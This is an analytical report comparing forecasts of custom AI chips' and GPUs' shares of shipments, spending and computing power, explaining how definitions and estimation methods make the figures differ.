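# Custom AI chips versus GPUs: forecasts of their shares of shipments, spending and computing power

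## What counts as a custom chip, and what a market share measures

AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations used in artificial intelligence. Training a large language model, or running a finished one to answer questions (inference), consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator does many more of these multiplications at once than an ordinary processor. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists. About half came from Nvidia, which sells its chips to other companies. Google ranked second, with chips it designed mainly for its own data centres.

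Forecasters disagree widely about how much of the market custom chips like Google's hold now and will hold later. Some of this is disagreement about the future, but much of it comes from differences in what they measure and which chips they count as custom.

### GPUs, custom ASICs and the firms behind them

GPUs (graphics processing units) developed from chips that draw images in video games. Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre GPUs are now programmable accelerators that any company can buy. A custom ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is an accelerator that one large buyer designs or commissions for its own work. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is the oldest large example. The core of its seventh generation, Ironwood, is a set of 256-by-256 grids of multipliers, a layout suited almost only to multiplying matrices (tables of numbers).

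Nvidia's GPUs also contain circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, so GPUs and custom chips differ less in their circuitry than in their commercial arrangements. Nvidia sells one design to many customers and sets its own price, while Google specifies a chip for its own models and pays a contractor to get it made.

That contractor is called the design partner. The TPU's main design partner is Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, Google draws up the high-level architecture, and Broadcom does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders and sells the finished chips to Google. The manufacturer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Amazon does more of the work in-house, through its chip designer Annapurna Labs, and leaves its partners a smaller profit. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the big cloud and internet companies that commission most of these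 chips, are called hyperscalers.

Most of the pairings below come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) and TrendForce's *ASIC Boom by 2027* (2025).

| Chip | Designer | Design partner | Manufacturer | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia | none | TSMC | any buyer |
| TPU | Google | Broadcom, MediaTek | TSMC | Google, Anthropic, other cloud customers |
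| Trainium | Amazon | Marvell (Trainium2), Alchip (Trainium3) | TSMC | Anthropic, Amazon |
| Maia | Microsoft | Marvell or GUC | TSMC | Microsoft, including OpenAI models it hosts |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | TSMC | Meta |
| OpenAI's accelerator | OpenAI | Broadcom | TSMC | OpenAI |
| Ascend | Huawei | none | SMIC, with earlier parts from TSMC | Huawei and other Chinese companies |

Sources disagree on the Maia row. Tom's Hardware names Marvell as Microsoft's partner, while TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, names GUC, a TSMC affiliate, for the Maia 200. Both could be right if they refer to different generations of the chip or different parts of the work.

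### Four kinds of share

"Market share" can mean at least four things here. Server share is the percentage of AI servers shipped in a period that contain a given type of chip. Unit share is that type's percentage of the chips shipped. Spending share, called revenue share from the seller's side, is its percentage of the money paid for accelerators. Compute share is its percentage of total rated computing power, which is the sum of the operations per second listed on each chip's specification sheet.

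All four come from one formula. If buyers take n₁ custom chips and n₂ GPUs, the custom share is

n₁w₁ / (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂)

where w is the weight that the counter gives each chip. For unit share the weight is 1. For spending share it is the price, for compute share the rated speed, and for server share one divided by the number of chips in a server. Whenever the two types differ in price, speed or packing, the percentages come apart. An invented market with one kind of GPU and one kind of custom chip is enough to pull all four apart:

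| In one year | GPUs | Custom chips | Custom share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 7,200 | 4,800 | 40% of units |
| Servers shipped (8 GPUs or 4 custom chips in each) | 900 | 1,200 | 57% of servers |
| Money paid ($30,000 or $10,000 a chip) | $216 million | $48 million | 18% of spending |
| Rated computing power (2 units or 1 unit a chip) | 14,400 | 4,800 | 25% of compute |

Custom chips could have most of a market by one measure and less than a fifth of it by another. The gap is smaller in the real market, where Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had about half of all units sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing power. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia "approximately 70%" of the AI chip market but doesn't specify what it measures, which makes the figure hard to use.

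Even when a forecast names its unit, analysts can count that unit in different ways. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell GPUs in cabinets of 72. If the GPU maker in the invented market did the same, and an analyst counted each cabinet as one server, its 7,200 GPUs would make 100 servers, and the custom server share would rise from 57% to 92% with no change in what anyone bought. Chip counts can vary too. Each Blackwell package holds two pieces of silicon, and Nvidia has lately counted each piece as a GPU. If the 7,200 GPUs were counted that way, they would become 14,400, and the custom unit share would fall from 40% to 25%.

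Spending is probably the least clearly defined of the four, because buyers pay for servers, networking and buildings as well as chips, and an estimate may include any of these. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of shipment estimates, counts only the chips. It values an Nvidia GPU at what the customer pays Nvidia and a TPU at what Google pays Broadcom.

### This year's deliveries and everything delivered so far

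A market share also depends on whether it is measured over the annual flow, meaning the chips delivered in one year, or the installed stock, meaning all the chips delivered to date. If buyers in the invented market had received 24,800 GPUs and 3,200 custom chips in earlier years, this year's deliveries would bring the stock to 32,000 GPUs and 8,000 custom chips. Custom chips would then make up 20% of the stock but 40% of the flow. The flow is the better guide to what buyers now prefer, but working out whose chips most AI runs on requires the stock.

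The market is growing so fast that a change in what people buy would show up in the total stock of chips within a year or two. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it covers sold over 10 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on one Nvidia chip) in 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold to date. About half of the stock was therefore less than a year old.

Flows, such as quarterly shipments, can change sharply from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled. The newer TPUs were faster, so compute share moved more than unit share.

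"Installed" is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI tries to count chips delivered and ready for installation, some of which still lack a building or a power connection, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

### Hard cases at the boundary

People use at least three definitions of "custom", mostly without stating them. A chip may count because it is not a GPU, because its designer built it around one large buyer's needs, or because that buyer keeps it for itself. A Meta chip that ranks Instagram posts meets all three definitions, but several more important products meet only some of them.

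A TPU that Google owns and rents out by the hour passes all three tests, since Google designed it, bought it and still has it, and every published share can count it as custom. Google Cloud has more than 100 "significant TPU customers", its chief executive Thomas Kurian told investors, as reported by Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Yet a customer who rents a TPU could have chosen to rent a GPU instead. Epoch AI notes, of its data on who owns AI chips, that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. A stricter definition would count a chip as custom only while its designer runs its own work on it, which would exclude rented TPUs. If half the custom chips in the invented market were rented out, the custom unit share would drop from 40% to 20%. Nobody outside Google could make this calculation for the real market,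 because Google does not publish how many of its TPUs it rents out and how many it uses itself.

A TPU sold outright is harder to classify. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, but kept most of its TPUs for internal use or cloud rental. The chips it sells are identical to the ones it keeps, so they count as custom under the design test but not under the stricter test, which requires a buyer to keep its chips to itself. If a quarter of the invented market's custom chips went to outside companies, the custom share of units would be 30% under the strict test and 40% under the design test. The design test seems better, because under the strict test a chip changes type when it is sold, and selling more TPUs to outside companies would look like a decline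 in custom chips.

The choice will soon matter. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts, for $84 billion, in 2027.

Outright sales also distort the spending share, whichever test applies. The same analyst assumes a 30% gross margin, so hardware that costs Google $70 brings in $100, and the recorded spending on it rises by 43% although the chip has not changed. The price also covers more than the chip, since Kurian describes a TPU system as including optical networking and software. An analyst who adds up sellers' revenues could count one chip twice, once when Broadcom sells it to Google and again when Google sells it on. Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU prices to reflect what outside customers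 pay.

Huawei's Ascend is an ASIC by design, but Huawei sells it to other companies, as Nvidia sells GPUs. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had documented training on it, and news reports say the same of DeepSeek. Ascends made up roughly 6% of the chips sold in 2025 and, on Epoch AI's estimates, about 5% of the computing power. A forecaster who sorts chips into "GPU" and "ASIC" will therefore show a custom share five or six points higher than one who counts only chips meant for a single buyer as custom. Leaving China out altogether removes the Ascend from the total and slightly raises every other chip's share.

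A test based on the number of buyers can classify the same chip differently from one year to the next. In 2024, one customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, supplied 79% of revenue at Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. A year later, sales of the same chip had spread across several large buyers. The test would have classified the chip as nearly custom in 2024 and as a general-market product in 2025.

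The last group consists of specialised chips on open sale, many of them for inference, from companies such as Groq and Cerebras. They are not GPUs, and no single buyer commissioned them, so they count as custom only under the crudest definition, which includes every AI chip that is not a GPU. Their sales are still too small to affect market shares much. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, when Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $200 billion. But Nvidia has since absorbed much of Groq, in what Epoch AI calls a quasi-acquisition. If Nvidia goes on to sell Groq's designs in volume, its market share will include chips that are not GPUs and can no longer be treated as the GPU share.

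### What the companies disclose

The companies do not publish the sales figures that would settle these questions. Google does not disclose TPU volumes. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet (2026), lists "TPU systems for sale to enterprise customers" as a main part of its inventory, but it includes the revenue in a single Google Cloud total of $24.8 billion. A quarter later, Kurian called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth but gave no number.

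Analysts therefore estimate TPU volumes from Broadcom's revenue, but Broadcom reports a single figure that covers all its customers and includes networking equipment as well as custom chips. For 2024, Epoch AI started with the $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue that Broadcom reported. Broadcom executives had said that custom accelerators made up 65 to 70% of such revenue, or $8 to 8.5 billion. Epoch AI then subtracted about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, whose spending was public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. It attributed the remaining $7 to 7.5 billion to Google and divided it by an estimated price per chip. Isolating Google's share has since become harder. In September 2026 Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for a single quarter, again as one figure, while shipments for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all growing,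 according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

Nvidia is more open, reporting revenue from computing hardware every quarter and unit counts occasionally. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwells outside China. The Blackwell figure counts pieces of silicon, two per chip, so it equals 3 million chips as buyers know them. Epoch AI's model, which uses revenue and prices, had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. That is fairly close for an indirect method, though the Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low.

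Estimates of custom chip numbers have had one comparable test, and they were less accurate than those for GPUs. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, based on satellite images of data centres and analysts' reports. A month later Amazon disclosed that over 1.4 million had "landed". The difference of 1.1 million chips is about 5% of all the accelerators that the big five designers had ever shipped. Meta has said only that it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, and Microsoft has said little about Maia.

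Epoch AI gives ranges for most of its estimates, typically a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the 4,800 custom chips in the invented market were an estimate with that range, the true number could be between 3,200 and 7,200. Even if the GPU count were known exactly, the 40% unit share could then be between 31% and 50%.

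## Forecasts of the custom share of servers and chips shipped

Published forecasts of custom chips' share of the 2026 market range from 28% to 46%. JPMorgan and the Taiwanese research company DIGITIMES expect custom chips to outnumber GPUs in 2027, while the research firm Omdia expects this in 2028. All of these figures refer to shipments in each year, not to the total hardware in use.

TrendForce counts servers, while JPMorgan, DIGITIMES and Omdia count chips. TrendForce published its split for 2026 in January, in *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), and looked ahead to 2030 in March, in *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026). JPMorgan writes for its clients, so its figures reach the public through press reports. 李 (2026), in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU*, covered its September forecast, and 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*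 covered an October update. DIGITIMES released *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) in October. Omdia published its forecast in August, and IT之家's *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026) gives the main numbers.

| Forecaster | Published | Unit | Year forecast | Custom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | January 2026 | AI servers | 2026 | 27.8% (GPUs 69.7%) |
| TrendForce | March 2026 | AI servers | 2030 | nearly 40% |
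| Omdia | August 2026 | chips | 2028 | 51% (10.5 million, against 10.1 million GPUs) |
| JPMorgan | September 2026 | chips | 2026, 2027, 2028 | 41%, 54%, 55% |
| JPMorgan | October 2026 | chips | 2027 | 56% of 26.4 million |
| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | high-end cloud chips | 2026 | 46% (derived below) |
| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | high-end cloud chips | 2027 | 59% of 25.951 million |

### Three figures for 2026

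The 46% follows from growth rates. DIGITIMES expects 25.951 million accelerators in 2027, up 64.5% on 2026, and 15.262 million ASICs, up 110.9%. Dividing each number by its growth factor gives the year before:

all accelerators: 25.951 / 1.645 = 15.8 million

ASICs: 15.262 / 2.109 = 7.2 million

ASIC share in 2026: 7.2 / 15.8 = 46%

The same division gives Nvidia about 7.7 million chips in 2026 (49% of the total) and Google 3.4 million (22%). The forecast for 2027 is 9.096 million chips for Nvidia (35.1%) and 8.009 million for Google (30.9%). Nvidia would sell 18% more chips than in 2026, but its share of units would fall by almost 14 percentage points.

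TrendForce's 27.8% is far below the 46% share of chips, even though counting servers instead of chips should raise the custom share. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts shipments of 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, with Google's TPU servers making up more than 40% of them and outnumbering Nvidia's. That is at least 1.86 million TPU servers, so Google's 8 million TPUs would average about four per server. Nvidia's 9.1 million chips would go into fewer servers, so its servers would hold at least 14% more chips on average than Google's. The number of chips per server could explain the whole gap between 46% and 27.8% only if custom servers held about twice as many chips as GPU servers.

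Differences in scope probably matter more. DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips for the cloud. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) describes a mid-range class of AI chips that mostly use graphics memory instead of the costlier high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in top accelerators. If TrendForce's server count includes these chips, a server with a couple of cheap GPUs counts the same as one with eight expensive GPUs.

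Even so, the numbers are inconsistent. "AI server" has no standard definition. TrendForce expected AI servers to make up 17% of all servers in 2026. Figures from Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute, reported by Lee (2026) in *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion*, imply 28%, out of about 16.5 million servers in total. Applying TrendForce's 17% to that total gives 2.8 million AI servers, of which 27.8%, or about 780,000, would be custom. Google's 3.4 million TPUs, at four to a server, would need more than that, leaving none for Amazon or Meta. So TrendForce either expects far fewer custom chips than DIGITIMES does, or counts several boards as one server. TrendForce's split is also the oldest of the three. In August it raised its growth forecast for AI servers in 2026 from 28% to nearly 31%, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31%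 YoY in 2026* (2026), but gave no new custom share.

Chinese chips could explain the gap between JPMorgan's 41% and the 46%. If Huawei's Ascend kept its 2025 share of roughly 6% of chips sold, not counting it as an ASIC would cut the 46% to 40%, and leaving it out of the market total as well would cut it to 42%. Both figures are within about a point of JPMorgan's, but this explanation is a guess about what JPMorgan includes.

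The JPMorgan and DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 are similar, with totals within 2% of each other and custom shares of 56% and 59%. They differ more on the split between TPUs and other custom chips. JPMorgan forecasts 9.5 million TPUs, according to 钛媒体, which leaves 5.3 million other custom chips. DIGITIMES forecasts 8 million TPUs and 7.3 million others.

### Why Omdia's market is smaller

Omdia forecasts a total of 20.6 million chips for 2028, 5.4 million fewer than DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027. Custom chips account for almost nine-tenths of the difference. The GPU forecasts are close, at 10.1 million from Omdia and about 10.7 million from DIGITIMES after subtracting its ASICs.

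A narrower definition could explain some of the difference. If Omdia's "custom" category excludes ASICs sold on the open market, it would leave out chips from Huawei and several smaller Chinese designers. But those exclusions seem unlikely to account for nearly 5 million chips.

Omdia has also been cautious about growth. In August 2025 it expected the market for data-centre AI chips to grow from $207 billion in 2025 to $286 billion in 2030, and thought growth was probably peaking. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone nearly reached the 2025 figure, so the new edition may well have started from too low a base.

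The 10.5 million figure also seems low given Omdia's own list of projects. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, ByteDance, Alibaba and Amazon all plan to launch or expand large chip programmes in 2027 and 2028, according to IT之家, and Omdia knows of at least three more that are undisclosed. Each is planned at a gigawatt or more. If Google shipped the same number of chips in 2028 as DIGITIMES expects it to ship in 2027, that would leave 2.5 million for all the other programmes combined. Amazon alone was due to ship about 1.5 million in 2026.

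Omdia's total for 2028 is probably too low, because other forecasts for that year are higher. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts over 15 million server ASICs in 2028. The Taiwanese broker Fubon expects 12.4 million GPUs from Nvidia alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*.

### From packaging wafers to chips

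Forecasters cannot watch finished chips leave the factory, so several of them estimate output from an earlier stage of manufacturing. CoWoS is TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its HBM side by side on a shared base, and most leading accelerators go through it. TSMC makes the bases on round silicon wafers 300 mm across. The inference from wafers to chips runs like this:

1. Estimate how many wafers TSMC can process. JPMorgan expected 115,000 a month by the end of 2026, according to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026).
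2. Divide the wafers among customers, using what suppliers and buyers let slip about orders.
3. Multiply by the number of bases that fit on a wafer. A common approximation for a base of area A (in square millimetres) is 70,700/A − 942/√(2A), where the second term allows for partial bases lost at the round edge.
4. Multiply by the yield, the fraction of packages that work.
5. Allow for the time between packaging and delivery.

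A base of 2,500 square millimetres fits about 15 times on a wafer. One of 3,000 fits only 11 times, so a 20% error in area becomes an error of about a quarter in chips. Delay matters because output is growing. Suppose a buyer's wafers run at 40,000, 50,000, 70,000 and 90,000 over the four quarters of a year, after 30,000 in the quarter before. TSMC packages 250,000 wafers' worth that year, but if chips arrive a quarter late, the buyer receives only 190,000 wafers' worth. With these invented figures the errors look like this:

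| Assumptions | Chips delivered in the year |
|---|---|
| 15 per wafer, 95% yield, no delay | 3.56 million |
| 11 per wafer instead of 15 | 2.61 million |
| 85% yield instead of 95% | 3.19 million |
| Delivery one quarter later | 2.71 million |
| All three changes | 1.78 million |

The errors multiply, and together they halve the count. They also differ between buyers because each chip has its own base size and ramp, so they can change the custom share as well as the total.

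Base sizes are about to change substantially. Tom's Hardware reports that Fubon expects Google's ninth-generation TPU, due in 2028, to carry four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon), and Google's use of manufacturing capacity to more than double that year. Fubon forecasts 12 to 15 million TPUs for 2028, less than double DIGITIMES's 8 million for 2027. An analyst who assumed the old number of chips per wafer would overestimate the number of TPUs.

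The method also assumes that CoWoS capacity limits output. This was reasonable while packaging was the scarcest step, and JPMorgan was still assuming it in January, when it raised its CoWoS capacity forecasts by 8% for 2026 and 13% for 2027 and raised its TPU forecasts with them. By October, DIGITIMES saw the bottleneck moving to HBM, circuit boards and the glass fibre and substrates that packages need. If memory runs short, TSMC cannot turn all the wafers it could package into finished chips. Some TPUs may also not use CoWoS, so a count of CoWoS wafers would miss them. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of an order for three million TPUs at Intel, whose packaging technology is incompatible with TSMC's.

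Some forecasters check their estimates against separate data. Counterpoint Research compares wafer use and capacity with data-centre spending and the growth of AI applications. The most detailed commercial model of this kind is probably SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, which covers 22 vendors and more than 85 products by quarter, with historical data from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. It estimates every product twice, once from orders for wafers, packaging and memory, and once from shipments tracked separately, and reconciles the two. It also tracks prices, more than 60 buyers, and the computing power each buyer has installed.

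The model also lists Nvidia's cheaper GPUs without HBM as separate products, labels Cerebras a "merchant" supplier and puts Huawei in a group for China, so a subscriber could calculate the custom share under several definitions. The public description names the chips, including TPU generations up to the eleventh, but omits the shipment projections, which paying clients receive in an Excel workbook.

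### How the forecasts have moved

Forecasts for 2026 have changed little. In December 2025, DIGITIMES's *Google TPU stays strong, Inventec confident for 2026 server outlook* forecast 3.325 million TPUs for Google in 2026, 1.47 million chips for Amazon, 600,000 for Meta and 330,000 for Microsoft. The October growth rates imply 3.42 million TPUs, 3% more. The four companies' chips total 5.7 million, compared with an implied 7.2 million for all ASICs. The other 1.5 million could come from Chinese chips, smaller American programmes or upward revisions for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

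By one estimate, deliveries are running slightly behind that figure of 3.4 million TPUs. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, from Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which implies about 485,000 in the second. If the first quarter matched the second and the fourth repeats the third's 65% growth, Broadcom's total for the year will be about 3.1 million. Google's second partner, MediaTek, would have to supply the remaining 330,000 or so. IT之家 reports that MediaTek expects $2 billion of TPU revenue in the fourth quarter, which would cover that many chips at about $6,000 each. Shipments could therefore reach 3.4 million, but only if growth has not slowed.

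Forecasts for 2027 have changed much more. Deep News reports that JPMorgan forecast 5 million TPUs in January. According to *Broadcom holds 18 month edge in custom AI chips*, the bank's analyst Harlan Sur had also expected 5 million before he put Google's target at 6 to 7 million. By October the bank forecast 9.5 million, 90% more than in January. DIGITIMES also expects custom chips to gain more in 2027 than in 2026. In December it expected ASIC servers to grow 64.2% in 2026 and GPU servers 43.8%. For 2027 it expects ASIC chips to grow 110.9%, while its figures imply about 25% for everything else. The units differ, but most of the predicted shift to custom chips clearly comes in 2027, and none of that year's chips have shipped yet.

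### When custom chips pass GPUs

The forecast date for custom ASICs to overtake GPUs in shipments has moved both earlier and later. Gartner (2024) expected ASICs to exceed half of data-centre accelerators by 2028, up from 30% in 2023. TechInsights' *Narrative*, a market report for the last quarter of 2024, had ASICs catching up with GPU shipments by 2026. In January 2026, Counterpoint Research forecast the crossover for 2028. By June, a DIGITIMES analyst thought ASICs could end the GPU's dominance in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *ASICs are coming for Nvidia's GPU dominance*), and DIGITIMES and JPMorgan now both forecast the crossover for that year. TechInsights' date looks too early, since the highest forecast share for ASICs in 2026 is 46%.

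TrendForce's forecasts seem to conflict. In October 2025 it wrote that it expected ASIC shipments to surpass GPU shipments as companies deployed more ASICs by 2026. In January 2026 it put ASICs at 27.8% of AI servers and GPUs at 69.7%. The October statement may have been about growth, because TrendForce also said in January that ASIC server shipments would grow faster than GPU server shipments.

If GPU shipments match the forecasts, custom chip shipments would have to fall 30% short of DIGITIMES's forecast, or 21% short of JPMorgan's, for GPUs to stay ahead in 2027. Misses of that size are quite possible a year out, given how far the TPU forecasts moved in 2026, though those revisions were all upward. If 1.5 million Chinese and other ASICs were no longer classed as custom, DIGITIMES's custom share would still be 53%. Counting each of Nvidia's 9.1 million chips as two GPUs, as Nvidia has lately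 done, would have a larger effect. The ASIC share would be 44%, and custom chips would not overtake GPUs in 2027 unless the analyst also split the TPUs.

Forecasts for later years agree less. JPMorgan's September forecast has the custom share almost flat in 2028, at 55%. That is hard to reconcile with Fubon's forecast of 12 to 15 million TPUs that year, which would put Google alone level with Nvidia or ahead of it. TrendForce expects custom chips to be in nearly 40% of AI servers in 2030. DIGITIMES expects Google alone to pass that level in 2027.

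## Why the share of spending differs from the share of computing power

Custom chips are forecast to make up 41% to 46% of the accelerators shipped in 2026, and 54% to 59% in 2027. Revenue figures for the same two years suggest that they account for about 17% of spending.

### Forecasts in dollars

Broadcom's targets are the firmest numbers for custom chips. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects AI revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Broadcom's fiscal years end around the start of November. These totals include networking equipment, and custom accelerators made up 73% of AI revenue in the quarter to 2 August. Tan expects networking to grow as fast as accelerators. If that share held, the accelerators alone would bring in about $42 billion, $84 billion and $168 billion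 in those three years.

JPMorgan puts the whole custom chip market at $60–70 billion in 2026. Subtracting Broadcom's $42 billion leaves $18–28 billion for everyone else. That remainder looks high, because Amazon's expected 1.5 million chips would cost only $6 billion at the roughly $4,000 it pays for a Trainium2. Newer Trainiums probably cost more, but JPMorgan may also be counting some networking.

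Nvidia's best-known figure, $1 trillion for Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, is a running total through the end of 2027, so it shouldn't be compared with another company's revenue for a single year. At Epoch AI's prices, Blackwell GPUs sold in 2025 account for about $130 billion of that total, which leaves up to $870 billion for 2026 and 2027. Broadcom's targets for those two years add up to $173 billion, or 17% of the two companies' combined total.

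Press reports credit Bloomberg Intelligence with a much longer-range forecast, in which custom chips reach $118 billion of a $604 billion accelerator market by 2033. If Broadcom comes within about 30% of its targets, its custom chips alone will pass $118 billion in fiscal 2028. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reproduces one analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion that year. The $604 billion total also looks too low, since Nvidia's $870 billion averages $435 billion a year without counting other companies' chips. Both amounts are probably out of date, but the 20% share they imply could still be about right.

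Press articles also give growth rates of 44.6% for custom chips and 16.1% for GPUs. Some present them as growth in shipments in 2026 and others as annual growth to 2033. They can't be annual rates for Bloomberg's dollar forecast, because a market that grows 44.6% a year to reach $118 billion in 2033 would start from $8.9 billion in 2026, and Google alone spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. As growth in 2026 shipments, the rates fit TrendForce's server forecasts. Applied to its 2026 split between custom chips and GPUs, they give total growth of about 22%, in line with the "over 20%" it was forecasting in late 2025.

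### How Epoch AI estimates chips and computing power

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPU v7 (Ironwood) counts as 2.33 H100e, and an Nvidia B300, the later version of Blackwell, counts as 2.53.

Counting the chips is the harder part, and Epoch AI uses a different method for each designer. For Nvidia, it uses remarks from earnings calls to split the reported computing revenue among products, then divides each product's revenue by its price. It estimates the B300's price at $38,000–49,000.

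For Google it works back from Broadcom's revenue, which gives about $12 billion of TPU spending in fiscal 2025, up from $7–7.5 billion in 2024. To get a price per TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs $4,600–5,500 to make. With a gross margin of 50–65%, Google pays $9,800–14,700 for it, and the median estimate is $12,000. Another research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

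This method estimates spending more reliably than computing power. Broadcom's revenue limits how much Google can have spent, but Epoch AI is partly guessing which TPUs Google bought. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly Google had moved from one TPU generation to the next. Its estimate of total spending rose by 3% and of the number of chips by 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%.

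The Trainium estimate has changed even more. Epoch AI had extrapolated from about a million Trainium2 chips in two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. To do this, it guessed what fraction of Anthropic's Trainiums were at those sites and what fraction of all Trainiums Anthropic used. One version of the calculation gave 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Replacing the published estimate of 2.5 million with Amazon's figure of 1.4 million removed about 740,000 H100e from the world total.

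Epoch AI's ranges are wider for new chips. In its January 2026 data, the range for TPU v7 shipments in the third quarter of 2025 was 24,000 to 78,000.

### One quarter, four shares

That is the latest quarter for which the January data are complete. The figures below use a reduced count of about 290,000 Trainium2 chips, to match Epoch AI's later spending estimates. Rated power is each chip's maximum sustained draw.

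| Third quarter of 2025 | Google and Amazon | Nvidia | AMD and Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.07 million (44%) | 1.03 million (43%) | 0.31 million (13%) |
| Spending | $4.7 billion (9%) | $39.5 billion (79%) | $5.8 billion (12%) |
| Computing power | 0.99 million H100e (27%) | 2.37 million H100e (64%) | 0.33 million H100e (9%) |
| Rated power | 0.47 GW (24%) | 1.27 GW (64%) | 0.23 GW (12%) |

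Google and Amazon took delivery of slightly more chips than Nvidia sold, but paid about an eighth as much for them. The uncertainty in the chip counts is far too small to explain the gap between 9% and 44%.

Nvidia also had the larger share of the stock at the end of 2025. Its GB200 and GB300 systems contained 3.4 million B200 and B300 GPUs, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. But Epoch AI found that Google was the largest single owner of computing power, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, because of its TPUs.

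Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate, compared with about 780,000 in the same quarter of 2025. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped rose from 0.8 million to 2 million H100e, because most of the 2025 chips were the smaller TPU v6e.

That is growth of 2.5 times, about the same as the whole market's. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the market kept to that trend, Broadcom's TPUs supplied just over a fifth of new computing power in both quarters. The share was probably lower in between, since You's figures imply about 1 million H100e of TPUs in the second quarter of 2026, or around 14% of a market growing at the trend rate.

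### Converting one share into the other

Let s be the custom share of spending, and let k be the price of one H100e from a GPU divided by the price of one H100e from a custom chip. Each dollar spent on custom chips then buys k times as much computing power, so

custom share of compute = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

The value of k depends on which chips the buyer is choosing between:

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
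|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |

For the TPU v7 compared with the B300, k is 3.3. If custom chips take 20% of spending, their share of computing power is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.8), or 45%. They would supply half of new computing power with 23% of spending.

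If the price of a TPU doubled and Google bought the same number anyway, the $20 spent on TPUs for every $80 spent on GPUs would become $40, and custom chips' share of spending would rise from 20% to 33%. Their share of computing power would stay at 45%, because the number and performance of the chips would be the same.

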